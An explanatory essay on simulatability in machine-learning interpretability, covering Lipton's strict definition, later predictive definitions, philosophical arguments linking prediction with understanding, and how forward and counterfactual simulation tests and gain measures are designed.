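# Simulatability as a test of interpretability: does understanding a model mean being able to predict its outputs?

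## What does it mean for a model to be simulatable?

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using rules or numbers learned from data. In supervised learning, the most common type of machine learning, a training algorithm uses a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs to produce a model that can give outputs for new inputs. For example, a model might take a CT scan and output a probability of cancer, or take a loan application and output "approve" or "refuse". Developers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of new examples for which its output is correct.

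Accuracy is often enough, as it is for a machine that sorts letters by postal code. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) explains that people don't need an explanation when mistakes have only minor consequences, or when long use has already given them grounds for trusting the system. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that the standard scores need only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so anyone who also wants an interpretation must have some aim that the scores do not capture. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions that are legal and ethical as well as productive, but has no formula for "ethical". The revised magazine version of the paper describes an applicant, turned down by a bank, who wants to know the reasoning in order to make a stronger application next time or contest a false premise.

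*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) retells a medical case in which the gap could have led to deaths. Researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could prioritize those at highest risk. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals had treated them aggressively. A hospital using the model would have given those patients lower priority. The test data contained the same pattern as the training data, so good accuracy did not reveal the problem. The researchers noticed it because the model's form let them inspect each feature's contribution separately.

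There is little agreement on what interpretability is. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but their definition doesn't specify what counts as understandable. One influential proposal offers a testable criterion, that a model is interpretable when a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. This property is called simulatability, though the term originally had a narrower meaning.

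### Carrying out the calculation

Lipton used "transparency" to mean some understanding of how a model works, and he described three levels of it. Simulatability is transparency of the model as a whole. Decomposability is transparency of its parts, and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For some simple models, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

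His definition of simulatability is strict. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Suppose a bank decides on loans with the following model, reading the rules in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. If the loan is no more than half the applicant's yearly income, approve.
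3. If the applicant has held the same job for at least five years, approve.

The model refuses applicants whom no rule covers. Someone who earns 40,000 a year, has missed no payments and asks for 15,000 doesn't match rule 1 but does match rule 2, so the output is "approve". If the same person asks for 30,000 after two years in the job, no rule applies and the output is "refuse". A reader can run this model in their head and hold all of it in mind at once.

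If the bank had 5,000 rules of the same kind, each would be as plain as before, so the model would still be decomposable, but nobody could contemplate all of it at once. The time needed for a single decision would depend on the applicant. At ten seconds a rule, an applicant with a missed payment would take ten seconds, while one who reached the end of the list would take almost fourteen hours.

Lipton suggested that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. His example was the decision tree, in which the number of branches can grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to any one answer. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured the second subtype by counting the operations a model performs on a given input.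 In one of their trees, an input that reaches its answer at a depth of five takes 17 operations, and one that reaches it at a depth of ten takes 32. When they asked 1,000 people to work through models by hand, participants took longer and were less accurate as the count rose. So the same model can be easy to simulate for some inputs and hard for others, which its size alone doesn't show.

It follows that no family of models is interpretable by birth. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

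f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A person can do this calculation by hand for three features, but ten thousand features require ten thousand multiplications, however simple the formula. Lipton concluded that a very large linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He granted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, accepts the point about large linear models and notes that as the number of features grows, the outputs become laborious to compute and people lose the overall picture of how inputs affect outputs.

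Models that pass the strict test do exist, and some are good enough to use. Murdoch and colleagues describe a list of seven if-then rules, which researchers derived from the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts strokes with competitive accuracy. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports short rule lists that use only age, sex and prior convictions and predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Lipton's scheme is also still in use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort the methods in a large benchmark by his three levels, and keep their decision trees simulatable by allowing them at most six levels of branching. They file linear models under decomposability. (They also apply "algorithmic transparency" to models whose path from input to output is open to scrutiny, where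 Lipton had the training algorithm in mind. These terms drift easily.)

### From carrying out to predicting

In the strict sense, simulating a model means carrying out its computations yourself. Some later studies kept this sense but described the task as prediction. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed people a set of rules about which food or medicine suits a fictional alien, and asked what the system would recommend in a given case. They used aliens so that outside knowledge wouldn't help. Participants had the full rules on the screen, and the researchers say explicitly that the task requires stepping through the model's computations, so predicting the output in this study meant carrying out the calculation.

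People can predict a method's results without working through a calculation. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The method in the paper picks out examples that summarise a large collection of images. In the pilot study, participants saw six groups of animal pictures and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. They did this by forming some idea of each group from the examples and applying it. They got 87.5% right when each group came with typical and untypical examples, and 56% when they had all the raw images to look through. These figures are weak evidence for the method because only four people took part, a limitation Jitkrittum (2017) noted when presenting the paper to a journal club. *Interpretability*,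 a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, repeats the definition as the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result". It also gives a second definition, based on how well people can understand what caused a decision, and it is far from obvious that the two are equivalent.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed an experimental task called forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The explanation may be the model itself or an account constructed afterwards for a black box, a model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. The test was therefore not limited to simple models, since a neural network that nobody could work through by hand might still become predictable with the right explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated the task as one possible way to measure the quality of explanations,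 alongside others such as asking people which of two explanations is better, and did not include it in their definition of interpretability.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", and they use "interpretable" in the sense of "simulatable". Their definition doesn't mention calculations, parameters or the size of the model. Recent work applies the term to explanations instead of models. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, describe simulatability as the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict a model's outputs, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines it similarly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says the term was "initially proposed" with the predictive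 meaning, and omits Lipton's earlier one.

Simulatability in the current sense is the degree to which a person or program can correctly predict a model's outputs on new inputs. The predictor is called the simulator, and the model is called the target model. A prediction is correct if it matches the target model's output, even when that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested people on a model that identifies birds, notes that a participant can name the bird correctly and still fail because the model got it wrong. Likewise, someone who is sure that a loan applicant would repay, but knows that the bank's model will refuse the loan, should answer "refuse".

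*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) puts the requirement in mathematical form. Write f for the target model, h for the user's mental model of it, and τ for a translation from the machine's terms into the user's, so that a row of codes becomes "missed a payment in March" and a 0 becomes "refused". In simplified notation, the user can predict the model's results if

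h(τ(x)) = τ(f(x))

for the inputs x in question. One may translate the input and let the user predict, or run the model and translate its output, and the answer has to be the same. The equation puts no condition on how h gets there. Räz draws a related line between understanding the function a model computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, and understanding its inner workings. Strict simulatability involves the workings. The predictive kind asks only about the function.

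### Three ways to predict a loan decision

Because the current definition is silent on method, it covers activities that have little in common. Take the bank's three-rule model again. A person with the rules on the table can execute the model, going through its own steps in its own order. Barring slips, the answer will be right for every applicant, however unusual. It will be right even if the person has no idea why a bank would want such rules. (Execution has grades of its own, and *one way to think about ml transparency* separates reproducing a single decision from knowing the procedure well enough to run it on a blank sheet of paper.)

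Executing 5,000 rules by hand is impractical for most purposes, but someone at the bank might summarize them as "refuse anyone with a missed payment, and approve the rest if the loan is at most half their income." A person who uses the summary is applying rules that someone else supplied, not the model itself. If the summary agrees with the full list for 95 applicants in 100, even someone who applies it perfectly will mispredict the model's decisions on the other five. When an algorithm produces the summary by fitting a simpler model to the original's outputs, the simpler model is called a surrogate model.

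Finally, suppose the bank keeps its model secret. The model may be a neural network with nothing inside that looks like a rule, but it makes exactly the same decisions as the three-rule model. An outsider has only forty past applications and the decisions on them. She notices that everyone with a missed payment was refused, and that among the others, the small loans were approved. She infers two rules from this and can apply them to new applicants. But if none of the forty applicants combined a clean record with a large loan and a long-held job, she could not have discovered rule 3, and she will be wrong about the first new applicant who does.

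A correct prediction is evidence of something different in each situation. If someone executes the model, it shows that they can follow instructions. If someone uses the summary, it also shows that the summary holds for this applicant. Only the outsider has had to find out for herself how the model behaves, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by coming to understand something, but she also has the most ways to go wrong. The studies by Friedler and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues test execution. Hase and Bansal's definition fits all three cases, but execution is impractical with a large neural network, so the simulator has to rely on supplied rules, inferred rules or a mixture.

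Besides examples, the simulator has an explanation, meaning any information about why or how the target model produces its outputs. Five kinds of explanation appear repeatedly in the research.

- Feature attributions give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, say −0.6 for the missed payment and +0.2 for the income.
- Rule lists state conditions under which the model gives a certain output, often only for inputs similar to one particular case.
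- Prototypes are typical cases for comparison, such as a past applicant who stands for a whole group of refusals.
- Concept-based explanations connect the model's internal computations with notions that people already have, such as "unstable income".
- Written rationales justify an output in ordinary sentences, and nowadays a language model usually writes them.

Of these, only a rule list can also be the model itself, as it is at the bank, and the simulator can then execute it. Given an attribution of −0.6 for one applicant's missed payment, the simulator still has to infer what the model will do with the next applicant, who also missed a payment but earns twice as much.

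## Why take prediction as a sign of understanding?

Anyone can check whether a prediction was correct, but there is no such check on whether somebody has understood. Hase and Bansal call simulatability especially useful because it "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". Getting from predicting to understanding takes an argument, which has four premises when one writes it out in full:

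1. Understanding a model has to show in something that a person can do.
2. A person who has only memorized past inputs and outputs cannot predict the outputs for new inputs.
3. A person who works from a few rules, short enough to hold in mind, cannot be copying the calculation of a large model.
4. Anyone who predicts reliably without memorizing or copying must have grasped what drives the model's outputs.

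If all four are true, a person who can use a few short rules to predict a large model's outputs on new inputs understands what causes those outputs.

Some philosophers would deny that understanding has to show in what people can do, because they hold that understanding why something happens is simply knowing its cause. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, answers them with an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming can give the right answer in an exam. But de Regt denies that she understands global warming until she also has some model of the climate, including the greenhouse effect, that connects carbon dioxide to warming.

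The bank that keeps its lending model secret illustrates the premises about memorizing and copying. The outsider who studied forty past decisions could memorize all of them and still be unable to predict the decision on the next applicant. If she predicts the next twenty correctly, she must have learned something general from the forty. She also can't be copying the model if it is a neural network with millions of weights and she has two rules in her head. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model of three rules, because anyone can memorize and execute all of it, so the argument is strongest for models that are too large for a person to run.

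The most doubtful premise is that, once memorizing and copying are ruled out, only a grasp of the model can explain correct predictions. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon (1989) describes trying many figs from one tree and finding them all tasteless. When a friend picks another, Salmon warns that it will be tasteless too. He is probably right, though he hasn't tasted that fig, isn't reproducing the tree's biology, and doesn't need to know what makes the figs tasteless. A simulator can likewise predict that each loan applicant will get the same decision as the most similar past applicant.

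### Four claims

How much the doubtful premise matters depends on what one wants to conclude. There are four claims that people can have in mind when they connect prediction with understanding:

- Identity: understanding a model consists in being able to predict its outputs.
- Sufficiency: anyone who can predict a model's outputs understands it.
- Necessity: anyone who understands a model can predict its outputs.
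- Evidence: being able to predict a model's outputs is a sign of understanding it, though the sign can mislead.

The sufficiency claim depends on the premises about memorizing, copying and what is left over, and these must hold without exception. One person who predicts well in some other way, as in the fig example, is enough to refute the claim. The claim doesn't depend on the premise that understanding must show in abilities, because it applies only to people who have already shown an ability.

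The claim that understanding a model requires being able to predict its outputs, by contrast, assumes that understanding must show in what a person can do and that prediction is one of the things in which it must show. The second assumption is needed because understanding might otherwise show only in repairing the model or explaining it to a colleague. How successful predictors make their predictions is irrelevant to this claim.

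The identity claim entails both sufficiency and necessity, but the two together don't entail identity. (A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but having equal sides is a different property from having equal angles.) The identity claim also needs the strongest reading of the premise about abilities, on which understanding is nothing more than an ability and the ability to predict is the only one that counts. It also fits badly with the rest of the argument, which excludes memorizers and copyists because they can produce right answers without something that other people have. If understanding is just the production of right answers on new inputs, those answers can't be evidence of anything further, and it shouldn't matter how anyone arrives at them.

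The evidence claim can live with exceptions. Let U stand for "this person understands the model" and S for "this person passes the prediction test". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds of U after a pass = odds of U before × P(S given U) / P(S given not U)

Passing a prediction test is evidence of understanding whenever people who understand the model pass more often than people who don't. Suppose half the participants in a study understand the model. If 90% of them pass, and 45% of the others also pass, mostly by memorizing, then two thirds of those who pass understand the model. If the researchers switch to new inputs and only 10% of the others still pass, the share rises to 90%. The premises about memorizing and copying can therefore have exceptions, as long as new inputs and short rules make it harder to pass without understanding and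 people who understand usually pass.

### One form for explanation and prediction

The boldest philosophical support comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, who argued that an explanation and a prediction are the same kind of argument. One of their examples is a thermometer dipped in hot water, in which the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, the tube expands, and the mercury sinks because it has more room. Then the mercury warms up as well, and it expands more than the glass did. Put formally, the explanation consists of statements about the situation, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, which together logically imply a statement E describing what happened:

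C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ and L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

The deduction must depend on the laws, and the premises must be true and testable by experiment or observation.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered the difference between explanation and prediction practical, not logical. We explain an event, such as a drop in the mercury, when we supply the premises after we know it happened, and we predict it when we start with the premises and deduce the event before it happens. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had the premises early enough could have used it to predict the event. By this standard, "a tire blew out at high speed" is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because nobody could have deduced the accident from that alone.

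The bank's rules seem to fit this pattern. If the model refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and this applicant missed one in March, then the model refuses this applicant. The bank could use the same two facts to explain a past refusal or to predict the next one.

Páez doubts that the pattern transfers to neural networks, replying to a 2021 proposal by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that a full description of a network's weights could serve as the laws. Hempel's laws have to be general, Páez points out, whereas the weights are a long list of particular facts about one artefact. A simulator's short rules are general about applicants, though they still concern only one model. They can also fail the requirement of truth. The summary of the bank's long rule list predicts well, but it is false as a statement about all applicants. Simulatability can therefore borrow only an analogy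 from Hempel and Oppenheim, and the analogy is closest when the simulator's rules have no exceptions.

Critics later attacked the view in its original setting, where it became known as the symmetry thesis. Hempel (1965) replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* by splitting the thesis into two claims. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but conceded that it was "open to question" whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. If we read "understanding" for "explanation", Hempel defended something like the necessity claim and left the sufficiency claim open.

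### Predictions that don't explain

Hempel retold a passage in which Galileo had already noticed the gap. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon fires farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. One of the characters in Galileo's dialogue says that understanding why this happens far outweighs having the information from others, or even from repeated trials. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, the range R of a shot with initial speed v at elevation θ is

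R = (v²/g) sin 2θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The sine is largest when 2θ is 90 degrees, so the best elevation is 45. But the formula also implies that shots at 40 and 50 degrees land equally far away, because sin 80° equals sin 100°. Galileo drew this consequence too, and remarked that perhaps nobody had ever observed it. The gunners could predict the best elevation as well as he could, but their rule of thumb told them nothing about 40 degrees and 50.

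A prediction can be reliable without explaining anything. Suppose that whenever the reading on a barometer drops sharply, a storm follows. One can deduce the storm from the reading and this regularity, in the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. But as Salmon says, the reading doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. He also gives the example of the tides, which sailors predicted from the position and phase of the moon long before Newton found the causal connection.

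The flagpole case concerns direction. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun stands at an angle α above the horizon, and

s = h / tan α

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-meter pole casts a ten-meter shadow. The pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but few people would accept that the shadow explains why the pole is ten meters high. Sylvain Bromberger, to whom Salmon credits the example, tried to repair Hempel and Oppenheim's account by adding a condition on answers to why-questions. According to Salmon, a critique by Paul Teller showed that the repair didn't work. Salmon himself attributes the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.

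The flagpole example is the lesser problem for simulatability, because a simulator works from input to output, as the model does. The barometer example is a serious problem. Suppose the bank's application form includes a code for the branch where the customer applied, and nearly all customers of branch 7 have missed a payment. The outsider notices that the model refuses branch 7 customers and predicts new decisions from the code. She will do well on new applicants without memorizing or copying anything, even though the model ignores the code. Her success refutes the premise that, once memorizing and copying are ruled out, only a grasp of what drives the outputs can explain good predictions.

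We can expose her mistake by changing the branch code on a branch 7 application and leaving the missed payment as it was. She will expect an approval, but the model will reject the application. Counterfactual simulation poses this kind of question. The simulator sees an input with its output and must predict the output for a changed version of that input. Philosophers in the tradition of James Woodward, who published a counterfactual theory of explanation in 2003, similarly tie explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Páez cites Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who extend the idea to understanding, which they equate with the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. By this standard, the barometer doesn't explain the storm either, since pinning its needle in place wouldn't stop the storm.

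This supports a prediction test better than the symmetry thesis does, but the support is limited. Páez objects that people can learn how to change an output from methods that vary one feature and hold the rest fixed, without learning why the output changes. In his view, a what-if answer amounts to understanding only if the person has some grasp of how the features depend on one another. Someone who learns that one applicant would have been approved for a smaller loan may not know whether the same is true of the next applicant.

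Alison Hills's (2016) account of understanding why something is so bears on this worry. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hills lists several abilities characteristic of such understanding, including following an explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Because the last of these is only one ability among several, her list does not support treating prediction as the whole of understanding, but it does give a reason to test people on cases other than the one explained to them.

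*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) supports the emphasis on short rules. It proposes a criterion for when a theory is intelligible. The criterion depends on context, so a theory may meet it in one period and not in another. Part of the criterion is being able to "see intuitively" what follows from the theory. A physicist who says straight away that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure has seen a consequence without calculating it exactly. Someone who can get the answer only by working through the equations may have the same theory and a more accurate figure, but is closer to the person who executes the bank's rules one by one.

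### Explanations that don't predict

Hempel thought it almost trivial that a deductive explanation could have served as a prediction, because its premises imply the event. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that some good explanations could not have served as predictions. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only people with untreated syphilis get it. If a patient develops paresis, we can explain it by the earlier infection. But by Salmon's figure, only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, so we should have predicted that any one of them would not.

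Hempel replied that the infection alone doesn't explain the paresis, because it so rarely causes it. Otherwise, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes, since nobody wins without one. Salmon grants that the case doesn't count against the thesis for strictly deductive explanations, but finds it quite telling once the thesis also covers statistical ones.

Whether an explanation helps us predict depends on which question it answers. The infection explains why this patient has paresis when a healthy neighbor doesn't, but not why he has it when three other infected patients don't, which is what one would need to know to predict it. The same can happen with a model. If a lender's model refuses a quarter of self-employed applicants and nobody else, a clerk who knows only this can tell a rejected applicant that being self-employed was part of the reason, and will rightly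 expect the next self-employed applicant to be accepted. She understands something about the model, but arguably doesn't understand its decisions.

Scriven's other example was evolutionary biology, which he thought could explain past evolution without predicting future evolution. Stephen Toulmin similarly observed that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species. Hempel answered Toulmin by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story includes the appearance and extinction of the dinosaurs but doesn't explain them. Only the theory can explain anything, and Hempel admitted that even the theory doesn't explain why the various kinds of dinosaur appeared. On this view, evolutionary biology explains less than people suppose, so its failure to predict doesn't show that a theory can explain without predicting.

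Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, argues instead that evolutionary theory predicts a great deal. It implies which kinds of fossil should turn up in rocks of a given age, that no human fossils will lie beside those of Tyrannosaurus rex, and how similar the genes of different species should be. These count as predictions even though the animals died long ago, because Douglas defines a prediction as a claim about something the predictor doesn't yet know. (The outputs in a simulation test usually exist already too, but the simulator hasn't seen them.) She accepts that the symmetry thesis failed, and blames its demand that an explanation predict the very event it explains. She instead requires an explanation to lead to some new, testable predictions.

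That is a much weaker link than the necessity claim. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict something about it, but perhaps not each of its outputs, which may be too much to ask for some very complex systems. But Douglas makes a good case for the evidence claim. She cites J. D. Trout's warning that the sense of understanding can arise from overconfidence and hindsight, when people settle on a story they would never have come up with beforehand. New predictions can test such stories. Torricelli, for example, explained why pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet by supposing that the weight of the air pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so, as Hempel describes, the air should support a column of mercury 34/14 feet high, or a little under two and a half feet, and Torricelli's experiment confirmed this.

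The outsider's explanation of the forty decisions she has already seen is less impressive, because she can keep adjusting it until it fits them. Douglas adopts this reasoning from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who made the argument about transparency). A successful prediction gives some assurance that nobody has fudged the theory to fit the evidence. Magnus and Douglas (2013), in *State of the field*, say that the value of such success is instrumental. Scientists could in principle get the same assurance in other ways, though in practice they rarely can. This is a reason to test whether people can predict a model's outputs, but it would make little sense if understanding were only the ability to predict.

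### Prediction as one ability among several

If understanding has to show in what people do, why should it show in prediction above all? Speith and colleagues propose describing the understanding of AI systems through six groups of abilities, which they illustrate with a system that ranks job applicants. Recognizing means knowing what an output stands for, such as that April is ranked tenth. Assessing means judging whether an output is inadequate or unreasonable. Predicting means anticipating what the system will do. Intervening means changing the input or the system to get a desired result. Explaining means saying what caused an output or how the parts of the system work together. Designing, the most demanding, means being able to specify the whole system.

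They place prediction in the middle of this range and don't think it requires knowing how the input becomes the output. In their example, a consultant with long experience of the hiring system can tell April that it will rank her well. To intervene, April would have to reason backward from the ranking she wants to the changes in her application that would produce it. A person may also have one of the more demanding abilities and lack one that is usually easier.

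Páez reaches a similar position by treating understanding as success in using what one knows. People may use their knowledge to predict what a system will do, but also to fix it, improve it, profit from it or game it, and he thinks there is no single benchmark. He describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested separately whether participants could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations made participants better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. If both tasks measure understanding, a study that used only the prediction task would have missed the improvement.

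On this view, the identity claim is false because prediction is only one part of understanding. The sufficiency claim holds only in a weaker form, that someone who can predict a system has one kind of understanding of it but may lack the others. The necessity claim weakens too, since a person may show understanding in some other way. Speith and colleagues grant that even all six groups of abilities together might not capture what understanding is, and say they wanted a useful way of describing it for research, not a definition.

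Speith and colleagues also discuss an objection from Maya Krishnan, who wrote in 2020 that an ability of this kind is "more plausibly a consequence of interpretability" than what interpretability consists in. Krishnan meant this as a reason not to define interpretability in terms of abilities. But the ability can still be evidence of interpretability, because consequences are often the best evidence, as a fever is of an infection. Speith and colleagues also consider the worry that someone might predict a system by luck, without understanding it, when it has only a few possible outputs. They answer that a lucky guesser doesn't have the ability, and that researchers can tell the difference by asking for predictions on a range of counterfactual cases. A lookup table that happened to contain the right answers would still pass this test.

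The abilities view also implies that a good test result is more useful to some people than to others. Before April applies, she may only want to know whether the system will rank her high enough for an interview, and a prediction test directly measures the ability to predict that. After a rejection, she needs to know what to change, and an auditor who suspects discrimination needs to judge whether the system's reasons were acceptable. Someone's success at predicting the rankings is at best indirect evidence of these other abilities, so it would be better to test them directly.

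## How is simulatability measured?

The basic score is the share of the target model's outputs that the simulator predicts correctly. Researchers usually want to know whether an explanation makes the model easier to predict. A high score alone can't show that, because people may already know the subject, guess correctly, or learn the answer from the explanation. In 2020, Hase and Bansal designed two tests to exclude these possibilities, and later studies still borrow from them.

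Their target models were two neural networks. One labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The simulators were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

### Forward simulation

The forward test has four rounds:

1. The participant studies 16 inputs, each with its correct label and the model's output.
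2. The participant puts the examples away and predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The same 16 examples come back, each with an explanation of the model's output.
4. The participant puts them away again and predicts the outputs for the same inputs as in round 2.

The result is the accuracy in round 4 minus the accuracy in round 2. Participants never see an explanation of a test input, so an explanation can only help if it teaches them something about the model that carries over to other cases. They also have to remember what they learned until the test, which some said was hard.

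Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two prediction rounds to the explanations alone. That is slightly too strong, since participants also see the examples and try the questions a second time. A group that repeated the rounds without explanations would show how much the repetition matters, but the study had none.

### Counterfactual simulation

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its correct label and the model's output, and predict the model's output on an edited version of that input. They then answer the same questions again with an explanation of the model's output on the original input. The explanation stays in view, so participants don't need to memorize anything.

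One of the reviews was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model labeled positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Some participants saw an explanation from LIME, a method that approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of a few features. The explanation gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edit keeps the two positive words and replaces the negative one with something similar, so a participant can correctly infer that the output will still be positive.

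A program made the edits by changing one to three entries in an income record or replacing a few words of a review with words of related meaning, which is why the edited reviews read so strangely. Doshi-Velez and Kim first described counterfactual simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) as a different task, in which a person says what must change in the input to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal thought this would be harder to run on a large scale because every participant would have to invent edits.

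### Four controls

The first control is to keep the explained items separate from the tested ones. Three earlier studies tested people on the same items they had seen explained, which makes the task trivial for many kinds of explanation. LIME, for instance, displays an estimate of the model's output along with the weights, so people can predict the output by reading the estimate. LIME would then appear to make the model highly simulatable, even if nobody had learned anything about the model. The counterfactual test also separates explained and tested items, because people see an explanation of the original input and predict the output for the edited one.

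Hase and Bansal also compared performance with a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. Their participants correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs on reviews and 71% on incomes before seeing any explanation. Without a baseline, researchers might attribute that accuracy to the explanations.

The third control addresses the task-solving shortcut, in which a person ignores the model and simply judges whether each review is positive. Because the review model was right about 81% of the time, this shortcut could score up to about 81% on ordinary test data. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, with positive and negative outputs equally common in each half. A person who labels every review correctly then scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering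 "same as before" also scores 50%. But the balanced inputs include far more model errors than a user would normally meet, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how often the user would predict the model correctly in practice.

Other researchers try to block this shortcut with instructions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer, whatever they believed. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gave much the same instruction to a language model acting as the simulator. Many recent tests use such automated simulators, though Poché and colleagues warn that they can bypass the explanations. An instruction is weaker than balancing, because a simulator that can't tell what the model would say may still give the correct answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training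 for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, went further than balancing and kept only questions on which the simulator and the target model disagreed about the correct answer. A simulator that just gives its own answers then gets every question wrong. But if each question has only two possible answers, a simulator that knew how the questions were chosen could get them all right by reversing its own answers.

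Finally, participants had to predict every output. Without this requirement, a study can overrate explanations that apply to very few inputs. Anchor, another method in the study, looks for a short rule under which the model's output almost always stays the same. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", the rule was the word "bittersweet". When the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", the rule no longer applied, so it gave no guidance. Suppose a rule applies to 10 inputs in 100 and predicts nine of them correctly. People who answer only when the rule applies will score 90%. If they have to answer every time and guess on the other 90, they will get about 54 of the 100 right, which is a fairer measure of how well they can predict the model.

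### Gain and normalized gain

Suppose a simulator predicts a bank model's decisions on 100 loan applications and gets 70 right without explanations and 80 right with them. Write A₀ for the accuracy without explanations and A₁ for the accuracy with them. The simulatability gain is

gain = A₁ − A₀ = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. This simple difference is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

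The gain is an average, so it can hide predictions that the explanations made worse. Hase and Potts also score each item separately. An item counts +1 if the simulator is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. A gain of 10 points could mean that, in every 100 predictions, the explanations corrected 10 and spoiled none, or that they corrected 25 and spoiled 15. In the second case, the bank should worry about the 15 spoiled predictions.

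A gain of 10 points is also easier to achieve from a baseline of 50% than from one of 89%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

In the example, this is 0.10/0.30, or one third, because the simulator got 30 applications wrong without explanations and 20 wrong with them. A value of 1 means the simulator predicted perfectly with explanations, 0 means the explanations did not change its accuracy, and a negative value means they lowered it.

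Normalizing can reverse a comparison. If another model's explanations raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, the gain is only five points but the NSG is one half, so these explanations look worse than the bank's by plain gain and better by NSG. The plain gain shows how many more predictions will be right, while the NSG shows what share of the baseline errors the explanations removed. When the baseline is high, the denominator is small, so a few predictions can change the NSG a lot. A drop from 90% to 70% gives an NSG of −2.

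The highest possible NSG is also often below 1, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an ideal predictor, which always names the model's most likely answer, would reach an NSG of only about 0.78 for one model, Qwen3-32B.

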